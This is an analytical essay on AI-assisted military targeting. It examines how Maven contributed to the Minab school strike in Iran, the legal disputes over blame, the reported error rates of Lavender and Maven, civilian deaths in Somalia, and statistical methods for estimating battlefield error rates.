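An analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged a remark about it in 2019, but the digital tool the analyst used had no link to the target database, so the remark never reached the people who later planned the strike. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. Torpey gives the same account, citing Bloomberg. Torpey and The Decoder may be relying on the same report, because The Decoder's version includes the DIA's response to questions from Bloomberg.

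The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the images used for the target were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, when the painted walls had been visible from above for at least a year, so their age would not explain the mistake. Either the images were too poor to show the markings, or nobody looked closely enough to recognise a school.

Senior officers may have known that their data were old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. They said that officials bypassed the warnings and that this contributed directly to the strike. The warnings seem to have concerned the target data in general, and nobody appears to have reported that a commander was warned about this building.

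The account of Maven's role also comes from anonymous officials, who told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidate targets and that Maven recommended it for the first day of the war. The software cut work on the target list from hours to minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said this pace left less time for further confirmation.

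Two more checks could have caught the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said that reviewers normally look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they ask for software to compare older and newer satellite images. This procedure is weak because the software best suited to finding a change runs only after a person has suspected one. The other check, target vetting, tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is optional, although a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether anyone requested either check.

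The name of the officer who approved the strike is not public. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a human made the final decision. He is probably right, because US doctrine leaves that decision to a commander, but a commander can approve a target without checking it.

Just Security puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., with 170 to 264 pupils present. It reports three missiles, while Torpey reports two. After the first hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Experts matched fragments to Tomahawk parts, the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk striking the base next door the same day, and no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks.

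Estimates of the death toll vary. A week after the strike, UN experts cited reports of at least 165 dead schoolgirls, according to Equipo Nizkor's *UN experts strongly condemn deadly missile strike on girls' school in Iran* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* repeats the Iranian authorities' total of at least 175 dead. In July, the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV gave a total of 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).

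More detailed counts are lower and closer together. Airwars (2026), which identified victims by name and reconstructed family trees, records at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. If these counts are right, the early figure of 165 schoolgirls was too high.

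### Competing accounts of the fault

Less than three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the software was largely not at fault. They blamed the analysts who build target lists years in advance. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was fixed and had probably been on Central Command's list for a long time. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

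In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review gave Bloomberg a different account, listing over-reliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated images. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old records and contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Albergotti's sources explained how the building got onto the list and Bloomberg's explained why nobody took it off. People created the entry and left it uncorrected long before Maven recommended anything. Maven could still have contributed by ranking the school among the first day's targets, by speeding up the process, or by making an unchecked entry look checked. Just Security suggests the last of these, that such a tool may have given an old label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

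Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence, so their account of what happened inside Central Command deserves more weight. But outsiders cannot compare it with the report the sources described, and Pentagon officials have some interest in sharing the blame with a contractor.

If staff did expect Maven to catch old data, they made a mistake like the one aboard the *Gettysburg*, where sailors drew conclusions from the silence of faulty equipment. The lack of a warning is reassuring only if the software can detect the problem. Suppose 1 entry in 100 is out of date, and the software flags 90 percent of outdated entries and nothing else. An unflagged entry then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of date. If the software cannot detect old entries at all, the chance is still 1 in 100. Among 1,000 unflagged targets, about one would be outdated in the first case and ten in the second,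 but the operator would see no warning in either. General training in questioning the software's recommendations might not have helped these staff, because they needed to know which checks it did not perform.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. After the strike, however, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said that these features had already caught some anomalies. By November, the company was focusing on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

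The new features make it harder to argue that nobody could have automated the check, but they do not prove that the old version was defective, since a company can improve a product that already met its contract. Whether Palantir shares the blame depends largely on what it had told users. Several former senior officers work for the company, some with clearances at Central Command's headquarters. Palantir's contract would be a poor defence if its trainers or manuals implied that Maven checked the age of records. If they stated plainly that it did not, the fault would lie with the staff who ignored this or the officers who failed to pass it on.

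The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to reduce civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that their number across the department had fallen by roughly 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

With 1,000 targets in a day, each member of a team of ten would have had 100 to check, so restoring the team would not have made a careful last-minute check possible. But a fixed building can be checked weeks in advance. If comparing a target with a recent image takes half an hour, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or an ordinary week's work for about 13 people. Haste is therefore a weak excuse for the Minab entry, unless planners added it at the last moment.

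Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If he is right, the Pentagon bought software that produces targets faster while the number of people able to check them was shrinking.

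### Legal assessments

Several legal assessments conclude that the strike probably broke the law of armed conflict, but disagree on whether it was a crime. Just Security argues that relying on data many years old is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The site was fixed, Iran was not preventing US forces from observing it, and unclassified satellite images showed that it had changed. Human Rights Watch also says that the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief in a target's lawfulness is enough. Even by that standard, officers would have to explain why it was reasonable not to check a recent image.

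Just Security argues separately that officers may have breached their duty to take constant care to spare civilians if they knew the result of the first hit before releasing the later missiles, or if they had programmed all the missiles in advance with no reassessment. The published evidence does not show which of these happened.

According to Just Security, a prosecution under the Rome Statute would probably fail because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school.

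The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Torpey quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission also found that the United States had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

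This disagreement is partly about law. The mission and Human Rights Watch treat recklessness as enough for a war crime. The Yugoslav tribunal took a similar view in Galić, but Just Security applies the stricter wording of the Rome Statute.

The rest depends on what people knew, so the warnings that CNN reported are important. A commander who had heard that target data for Iran were years out of date, and who approved hundreds of targets anyway, could expect some of them to be wrong. That could support a finding of recklessness, but it would not prove that the commander knew this building was a school.

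The mission had little direct evidence on that question. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the report drew on interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, video, experts and 75 documents from the Iranian government, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). That material covered Iran's killing of protesters as well as the war, and the mission could not enter Iran. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Without US records or testimony, its finding that the United States was aware of the risk is largely an inference.

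"Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the finding concerns a state, whereas a criminal court would have to convict a person. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases itself.

Command responsibility looks no more promising. According to Just Security, it would apply only if a commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The statute's "should have known" standard is less strict, but even under it a commander would not be liable if the subordinates honestly mistook the school for part of the base, because they would have committed no crime.

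Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, the most realistic charge because it requires no intent to hit a school. Just Security reads the article as covering only uniformed personnel, so a civilian intelligence analyst or a Palantir employee could not be charged under it, even if one of them had made the decisive mistake.

### An unpublished investigation

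On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had already found the United States responsible, which contradicted President Trump's suggestion that Iran had hit the school. Bloomberg later reported that some Pentagon personnel had known within hours. According to Gizmodo, investigators did not yet fully understand how the faulty label had reached Central Command, and were examining the possible role of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images.

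The Pentagon launched a formal investigation the same month, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation, which avoided the problem with the Kabul strike, where a general reviewed a mistake by his own command. But Egypt Independent cites lawmakers who said that the general submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command had held it since. The command under investigation therefore had some control over when the findings came out.

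On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. A month later, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the investigation was in its final stages.

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate, standard intelligence review of the strike. This review could be as important as the command's own inquiry, because the faulty entry came from the DIA, not Central Command. DIA staff may have had reason to be cautious. Egypt Independent reports that the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job after the press covered an analysis that undermined Trump's claims about the effectiveness of US military action. Nobody has shown that his departure affected the Minab review.

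In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask about the role of Maven and other AI tools in identifying the site. The Pentagon gave no public answer and cited the ongoing investigation. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that it release the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged Washington at a UN session in March to finish its inquiry, according to Reuters' *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe* (2026). At the same session, Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to investigate the strike as a war crime.

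By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months. According to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. A month after the elections, there was still no public sign that the Pentagon had released the report or disciplined anyone.

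The investigation had to trace a label through several agencies over about ten years, which can justify taking a long time. But the officials' account suggests that the delay since the summer has had little to do with gathering evidence. While the investigation continues, it also serves as an official reason not to answer questions about Maven.

### Assigning blame for old data

On the published evidence, Maven processed a false entry as if it were true. Torpey describes a different kind of error in a separate episode, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. An investigator of that episode would start with the model, whereas an investigator of the Minab strike has to start with the database entry and ask who could have corrected it, whether they knew enough to do so, and whether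 it was their job.

Each person and organisation involved has a possible excuse, and most of these excuses depend on records the Pentagon has not released.

| Who | Possible excuse | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who saw the changes in 2019 | Recorded them in the tool provided | Rules on where to report such changes |
| DIA staff responsible for the entry | Never received the remark | The entry's review history and the images reviewers used |
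| Central Command officers who planned the strike | Trusted the DIA and had little time | Dates shown on screen, time spent, any request for vetting |
| Staff who relied on Maven | Believed it flagged old records | Training material and user manuals |
| Palantir | The government was responsible for the data | The contract and what the company told users |
| Senior commanders | The warnings did not mention this building | The warnings and any replies to them |

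The analyst from 2019 has the best excuse. That analyst is the only employee known to have noticed the problem, and blaming them for not pursuing it would discourage others from writing down what they see.

The DIA staff are harder to judge because their failure was an omission that lasted for years, probably through several changes of personnel. A prosecutor would need to identify when a particular person should have re-checked the entry. If a rule required a check every two years, the review history would show who missed the deadline. Without such a rule, there may be no individual to charge, and the blame falls on the officials who ran a target database without requiring regular checks.

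Those officials could not easily claim that they were unaware of the problem. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had flagged long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. Just Security cites an earlier example of the danger, the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reportedly happened because the United States relied on an outdated map. Holland Michel argues that it can be unfair to blame a system's builders for a fault nobody knew about, but that argument does not apply to the people who ran this system, because its deficiencies had already been reported.

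However, faults higher up do not clear the officers who planned the strike. They could have found the school on a current image or an online map, unlike Simpson's commander, who has no way to assess the machine's advice herself. If they read in the guidance that Maven verified the age of its data, they have a reasonable excuse for trusting it. If they only assumed so, the excuse is much weaker, and their superiors would have to explain why nobody corrected the assumption.

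Minab is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap. Nothing reported so far suggests that the machine behaved unpredictably, and several people had enough knowledge or control to prevent the strike. They are hard to hold responsible because outsiders cannot tell who knew what. Publishing the report, with witnesses' names removed if necessary, would help more than a new theory of liability for machines.

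The case also shows a problem with measuring the accuracy of such systems. If testers had checked Maven's recommendations against the target database, they would have counted its recommendation to strike the school as correct.

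## Error rates reported for systems in use

Most public accuracy figures for targeting systems come with little explanation of what testers checked the output against. Lavender's error rate comes from anonymous Israeli officers, Maven's accuracy figures come from the Pentagon through journalists, and the figures on civilian harm in Somalia come from an outside group that counts deaths. These figures measure such different things that they are not a sound basis for ranking the systems.

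### Lavender

Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, the original +972 Magazine and Local Call investigation, traces the 10 percent figure to about two weeks into the war, when Israeli intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the Lavender system had marked. They found that the system was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved it for general use, and officers told Abraham that from then on they had to treat a marking more or less as an order.

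If 10 percent of the 37,000 names on the list at its longest were wrong, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That number is uncertain because the staff checked only a sample. If they checked 300 names, for example, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000.

A bigger problem is that the sample may not represent the list at its longest. Abraham's sources said the number of names depended on where the army set the cut-off score, and on days with too few targets they attacked people with lower scores. Names added this way are usually less reliable. Suppose the list had 20,000 names, 10 percent of them wrong, and a lower cut-off added 17,000 more, 30 percent of them wrong. The full list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19 percent. The army would have needed a new sample each time it moved the cut-off.

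The staff's definition of an error is also unclear. Hamas governed Gaza and also had a military wing, so a police officer or a clerk could be affiliated with Hamas without being in that wing. If any affiliation was enough, identifying such a person as a target would have counted as correct, even though the law of armed conflict generally protects him. Elsewhere Abraham describes the 10 percent as people who were not in the military wing, which implies a stricter test. One source called the boundary vague and asked whether people who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, fell within it.

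Accuracy could have fallen after the check even if the cut-off and definition stayed the same. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. People in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, so a correct marking could lead to the wrong man a month later.

The same 3,700 mistakes would give a much lower error rate if divided by Gaza's population. Lavender analysed data on most of the territory's 2.3 million residents, so the military could say that the system had wrongly marked fewer than 1 resident in 600. Like the Patriot batteries' 1 in 20,500, that rate is little help to an officer deciding whether to bomb a particular man's house. The staff sampled only people whom Lavender had marked, so their check could not measure how many militants it missed.

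The 10 percent figure also excludes people killed alongside the target. Abraham's sources said that the army usually bombed marked men at home, at night, and that in the first weeks it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If an air force destroyed 100 such homes, killing everyone inside, and Lavender was wrong about ten of the men, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. A perfect system would have spared ten homes and 110 civilians, but the other 900 civilians would still have died because the policy allowed those strikes.

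Lavender was also only the first of several steps. Other software linked each man to a house and alerted officers when he came home, and Abraham reports that on several occasions the man was not there when the bomb fell. Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, on the danger of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If three successive steps were each right 90 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, only about 73 percent of strikes would reach the intended man. Lavender is the only step in Gaza with a reported error rate.

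The 20-second human check could do little about these errors. At that speed, 20 people could check all 37,000 names in one twelve-hour shift. The content of the check mattered more than its length. Officers listened for a male or female voice, on the assumption that a woman on the list was probably a mistake. If most errors involved a phone that another man was using, a longer check of the same kind would not have caught more of them.

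The Israeli military rejects this account. It told Abraham that no kill list existed, and it said in a statement quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, in which the head of an AI centre in Israeli military intelligence described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold for attack. The lecturer did stress that people make the final decision.

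The Cove notes that the error rate, the time per check and the length of the list remain in dispute. The officers' account is somewhat more credible because B., who told Abraham that the system had "proven itself", was among those who described its mistakes. The military has not published an error rate. It could publish one without conceding that Lavender selects targets, because the share of wrong entries in a database is also an error rate.

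### Maven

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are older than the version US forces used in Iran. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The Air Force Times article gives no sample size and does not define a correct identification.

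Depending on its definition, the 60 percent figure could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks and missed 40, or that 60 of every 100 things it labelled as tanks were tanks. In the second case, the other 40 might be tractors or lorries, and somebody would have to notice before a strike.

The figures also don't measure how well people and software perform together, although armed forces use Maven this way. If the percentages are shares of tanks found and the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, an analyst who looks only at what Maven flags will find about 50 tanks in 100, fewer than the analyst would find alone. Under the same assumptions, an analyst who also searches all the images and keeps whatever either of them spots will find about 94, but will probably collect more false alarms. The choice of procedure could therefore matter more than a better model would.

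An analyst searching everything would also lose the software's main advantage, which is speed. Maven can scan far more video than any team could watch, so a commander might reasonably prefer finding 60 percent of the tanks in a whole province to finding 84 percent of those in one valley. This is a good reason to use Maven for searching, but not to rely on its labels when deciding what to bomb.

Sources explain the "below 30 percent" accuracy figure differently. Air Force Times attributes it to weather and visibility. Airwars links it to desert terrain like that of western Iraq, where weather can quickly change the landscape. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), summarising an investigation that cites Katrina Manson's book, applies it to the first generation of Maven models in unfamiliar terrain, and adds that their accuracy was at times below 10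 percent. These could be separate tests with similar results, or one figure repeated without its original context. Either way, it would be wrong to apply it to Maven in 2026.

Accuracy can also change quickly. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven was not adapted to snow or to tanks there. The US team gathered more satellite images, pressed technology companies for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight. Test results from the previous week would have been of little use in judging the new version. Manson also says that algorithms can become less accurate with use, so the new version needed further tests.

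No newer official accuracy figure appears to be public, although Maven has become much more important. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Multiplying those strikes by the old 40 percent error rate would give a badly misleading count of errors, because many of the targets were fixed sites that analysts had listed years earlier, and Maven may have helped with a strike by choosing the munition or preparing the paperwork. Without a current figure, outsiders cannot estimate even roughly how many mistaken strikes the software contributed to.

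### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, told Defense One that an experimental targeting program was correct about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. He said the program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

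The result is a warning about confidence scores more than about accuracy in general. An operator who believed the score would have expected 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations, but there would have been about 75. A common way to save time is to check only the recommendations that the software is unsure about, but a headquarters that reviewed only those scored below 80 percent could have missed most of these mistakes.

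The general called the program "confidently wrong" and said the algorithm was not at fault because his service had supplied the wrong training data. By that account, the people who chose the data caused the failure. GZERO Media reports that models trained in one environment still fail in another. The Air Force test served its purpose by exposing the problem in an experiment, but it cannot show how often operational systems fail, because the Air Force had not fielded this program. The Air Force has published no similar figure for the systems it has fielded.

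### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, The Intercept, 2026) compares the two years before that with the two years after. Its figures come from Airwars, which built its Somalia database from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and military documents that journalists had obtained, with records going back to 2007 (The Intercept, 2020).

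| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

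The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about 9) to one in five of the later ones (about 31), but this rise could be due to chance. If nothing about the strikes had changed except their number, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in four. The death figures are even harder to interpret, because a single strike on a crowded house could noticeably change the average.

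The increase also has other possible causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Bot Mutiny reports that US forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and no civilian would be harmed, and that the administration loosened those rules. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm per strike without new software.

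The timing of the increase also counts against Maven as the main cause. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the number in the year before (Purkiss, 2018). Nearly all of that year had passed before Maven arrived. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) gives US Africa Command's own figures for Somalia, which are 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in the first months of 2019. The sharpest acceleration after Maven's arrival therefore came more than a year later. Staff may have needed that year to learn the system, but a new offensive would produce the same pattern.

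A better comparison using Airwars' records would start the "before" period on the day the rules changed. Both periods would then fall under the looser rules, leaving fewer differences between them besides Maven. The first period would be short, so only a large effect would be detectable. Researchers could also compare Somalia with a country where the same rules applied but US forces did not have Maven.

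There is also some doubt about which strikes were American. *Appendix A* (2023), a study that drew on Airwars' data, found 329 likely US strikes against al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda in Somalia, of which Africa Command had claimed 245. Other air forces were also bombing the country. A Guardian article archived by News Sniffer describes a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes between January 2016 and October 2017, which classed only 14 as US-supported and attributed 42 of the 57 civilian casualties to Kenyan forces. If Airwars attributed some Kenyan strikes to the United States, its "before" figures are too high and the real increase was larger. The real increase was smaller if the group missed more deaths in the earlier period, which may have happened if reporters paid closer attention to US strikes as the campaign grew.

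The official casualty figures are also a poor basis for comparison. The Pentagon told Congress its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). Africa Command denied any civilian deaths until April 2019, when it acknowledged two casualties from a strike a year earlier and called the omission a reporting error, according to PRI (2019). By these figures, deaths rose from zero to two, which is too few to support any conclusion about Maven.

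Africa Command argued that al-Shabaab benefits from allegations of civilian deaths, circulates old or doctored footage and forces local people to make false claims. Such propaganda is a good reason to check each report, but it cannot explain why the command took a year to acknowledge the deaths of a woman and child, whom Somaliland Current identifies as the victims of the 2018 strike.

Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes in Somalia used Maven. Shabibi notes that the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria is also classified. If Maven contributed to only 30 of the Somalia strikes, the other 123 would dominate the average, and overall harm could rise even if Maven had made its 30 strikes safer. Maven could also have made its strikes more harmful without overall harm rising.

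Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data are too weak to rule out a modest benefit, or to establish that Maven made individual strikes more dangerous. They do weigh against any claim that Maven made the US campaign as a whole safer for Somali civilians. They are also consistent with Maven having found more targets faster, as its designers intended, which could have increased the number of deaths without raising the error rate per strike.

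The early models' poor accuracy elsewhere is weak evidence of their accuracy in Somalia, because the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. The choice of Somalia as an early site is more troubling. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US conflicts. Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there. The risks to people living near a strike were no lower, and a military that tries out software where few outsiders are watching will also learn less about its mistakes.

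### Claims of better accuracy

Armed forces and their suppliers often say that AI makes targeting more accurate, but their public claims about systems in use are much vaguer than the figures critics cite against them. Some of the claims may be right. A program could plausibly help by detecting a playground in an image or a family entering a building. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some people see AI as a way to reduce civilian deaths, while others think it cannot replace professional judgement.

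The Israeli military told the press that it had bombed Gaza with "a high level of precision", but the statement quoted by Arab News gives no figure. Precision can mean that a bomb landed where the crew aimed it, which doesn't show whether the target was a militant. Abraham's sources said that the army used unguided bombs on junior militants to save expensive bombs. RUSI judges that Israel used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

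Asked about Somalia, Palantir said that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians, but again gave no figure. US officials have been much more specific about output. Airwars reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". The hourly total does not show how many of the chosen or dismissed targets were valid.

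Casualty totals cannot settle the matter for either side. People familiar with Israeli practice told NZ Herald that the military had greatly increased the number of civilian deaths it would accept. Some thought automation had made this possible by supplying so many low-level targets. If they are right, the death toll in Gaza reflects policy, the number of strikes and the software's mistakes, and the total alone does not show how much each contributed.

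Official admissions of harm have the same limitation. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) described a Pentagon report to Congress on strikes in Yemen in 2025. The admission is unusually large, but a count of the dead does not show whether the targets were wrong or whether commanders attacked valid targets with many civilians nearby.

### Figures that no military publishes

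No military publishes the share of its AI system's recommendations in combat that turned out to be wrong. No military publishes error rates for analysts doing the same work with and without the software either, a comparison that Heller's argument for AI weapons requires. It is equally unclear how often operators overrule the software.

Information on missed targets is almost as scarce. One of the few public estimates comes from Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's impression of drone weapons, so it is of little use for judging a system like Maven.

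Secrecy is reasonable for some of these figures, because an enemy who knew that a model failed in snow or could not recognise a certain kind of netting would take advantage of it. It is much harder to see how an enemy could exploit the number of strikes that involved AI, or the share of recommendations that analysts rejected last year. Yet disclosure is becoming rarer in places. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, shortly before a record year of bombing.

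Some of the figures may not exist even in classified form. Central Command could not say whether Maven had contributed to the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and a command that cannot tell whether a system contributed to a strike cannot calculate the system's error rate, even for its own use. Finding out need not take long. If an analyst needs half an hour to check a name or a building properly, a sample of 300 takes 150 hours, less than one day's work for a 20-person targeting team.

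## How to estimate an error rate from battlefield records

When estimating an error rate from a sample of checked recommendations, it is easy to divide by the wrong total and even easier to forget the recommendations that operators rejected. Statisticians have faced the same problems in medicine, lending and criminal courts, and many of their methods also suit targeting. The targeting figures in the worked examples are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

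### Base rates

Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 2 percent are valid targets. It correctly classifies 95 percent of the valid targets and 95 percent of the other objects.

| | Valid target | Not a valid target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flagged objects are valid targets, so the system's precision is 28 percent, although its developer could truthfully call it 95 percent accurate. Precision is low because other objects outnumber valid targets by 49 to 1. A low base rate caused the same problem with the Patriots in Iraq.

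The general formula is

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, r is the share of valid targets that the system flags (its recall), and f is the share of other objects that it flags by mistake. With the same software, precision would be 4 percent if 1 object in 500 were valid, 83 percent if 1 in 5 were, and 95 percent if half were. A test on equal numbers of tanks and tractors would therefore make the system look much more reliable than it would be over a real province. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the testing of AI-enabled systems, lists precision and recall among the things to measure and asks for test data that resemble real operations. For precision, the resemblance has to include the base rate.

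A successful campaign can also lower precision. If the army destroys half of the 200 valid targets and the enemy does not replace them, only about 16 percent of the flags in the next search will be correct, even though the software has not changed.

A human check helps a great deal if it is independent. An analyst who is also right 95 percent of the time would approve about 180 of the 190 valid targets and about 25 of the 490 false alarms, which raises precision to 88 percent.

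### Recommendations that nobody tests

Battlefield records rarely contain enough information to fill in a table like the one above. Suppose that operators accept 800 of 1,000 recommendations to strike, and that reviews find 40 of the 800 to be wrong. The precision of the accepted recommendations is 760 out of 800, or 95 percent. The system's precision also depends on the 200 recommendations that operators rejected, and because nobody struck those targets, nobody learned what they were. It could be anywhere from 76 percent (760 out of 1,000), if all 200 were wrong, to 96 percent (960 out of 1,000), if all 200 were right.

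The range is 20 percentage points wide because operators rejected 20 percent of the recommendations. More records of the same kind would not narrow it, since 100,000 recommendations with the same proportions would also give 76 to 96 percent. The tradition of calculating such limits goes back to the economist Charles Manski. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) build on it in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* and warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can misrepresent a system's performance.

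Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their example, a judge deciding on bail can learn whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a company that wanted software to help decide on small loans. Past records showed whether borrowers had repaid loans that a human officer had granted and the software would have refused, but there were no repayment records for loans that the officer had refused and the software would have granted. Similarly, an army testing new software on old records can check the software's advice against strikes that took place, but cannot check its advice to strike targets that operators had turned down.

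The most famous wartime example comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of a bomber's parts even though engineers could examine only the bombers that returned. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) explains that the damage on those planes is informative only after adjusting for their survival. The statistical point is sound, although the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* cautions that most of the popular story is "plausible reconstruction".

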